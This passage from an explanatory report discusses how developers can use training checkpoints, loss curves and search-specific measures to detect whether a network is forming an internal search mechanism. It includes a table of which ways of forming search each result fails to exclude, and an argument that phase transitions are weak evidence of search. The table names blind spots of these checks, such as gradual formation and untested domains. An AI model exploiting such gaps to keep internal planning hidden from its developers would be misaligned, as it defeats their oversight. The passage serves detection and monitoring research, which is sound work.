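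If training will continue, the training history also shows whether parts of a search mechanism are developing. A network might have an increasingly accurate predictor of consequences but no sign yet that it uses the predictor to choose. Researchers would need earlier checkpoints to see that the predictor is improving, because the latest checkpoint alone would show only that it exists.

The training history also helps to test explanations. Barez and colleagues note that an account of one checkpoint may not hold for others, and recommend testing it on neighbouring checkpoints and on runs with different random seeds. Engineers can also restart training from a saved checkpoint with a change, such as removing the puzzles that reward planning. If search then fails to form, they have learned something about its cause, whereas disabling a mechanism in the finished network shows only that the network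 depends on it now.

These uses mostly require the developer to know what to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, in nearly all the published cases researchers first worked out how a finished mechanism operates and then looked for signs of it in earlier checkpoints. Developers can't use this method for a kind of search that nobody has found.

### What each result excludes

Search can form in several ways, and each result rules out only some of them. The table below assumes frequent checkpoints. "Smooth" means that a curve has no jump, and "flat" means that a search-specific measure stays at zero.

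| How search forms | Smooth aggregate loss | Smooth losses on subsets of the data | Flat search-specific measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abruptly, and it helps with many inputs | Mostly excludes it | Exclude it | Exclude it |
| Abruptly, but it helps with few inputs | Doesn't exclude it | Exclude it if a subset isolates those inputs | Exclude it if the tests include those inputs |
| Gradually, one step of look-ahead at a time | Doesn't exclude it | Don't exclude it | Exclude it if the tests need look-ahead |
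| As many small planners, at different times | Doesn't exclude it | Exclude only abrupt planners in the tested domains | Exclude only planners in the tested domains |
| By taking over from memorised answers that were already right | Doesn't exclude it | Don't exclude it on the training data | Exclude it only if they measure the network's internals |
| In a domain that nobody tested | Doesn't exclude it | Don't exclude it | Don't exclude it |

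"Exclude" here means "make much less likely", since every measure has some miss rate. The fifth row depends on internal measures because extra thinking time can't improve answers that are already right.

### Reading any transition as search

The opposite error is to conclude from a transition that search has formed. With the original inputs, 84 of the 200 runs that produce search show a jump, as do 80 of the 800 runs that don't produce it. A jump therefore raises the probability of search from 20% to 51%, which would be a good reason to investigate.

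But that result depends on assuming that only 10% of search-free networks show a jump, a figure that is probably far too low for many measures. Induction heads form abruptly, even though they copy text without comparing alternatives. The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues reported involved grammar and carrying digits.

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) counted transitions in 75 training runs of image classifiers, which have no obvious need for search. It measured how well each network's activations separated the image classes, and counted any change between readings of more than 5% of the starting value as a transition. Group averages ranged from 0.4 to 8.7 transitions per run. Readings were taken every five epochs (passes through the training data) over 50 epochs, so the maximum was about ten, and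 in some groups nearly every interval between readings counted as a transition.

If 95% of search-free networks have at least one jump, and networks that search have jumps unrelated to search just as often, seeing a jump raises the probability of search only from 20% to 20.4%. The developer would learn more by running a search-specific test on the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. If the result is zero at both, something other than search probably formed.
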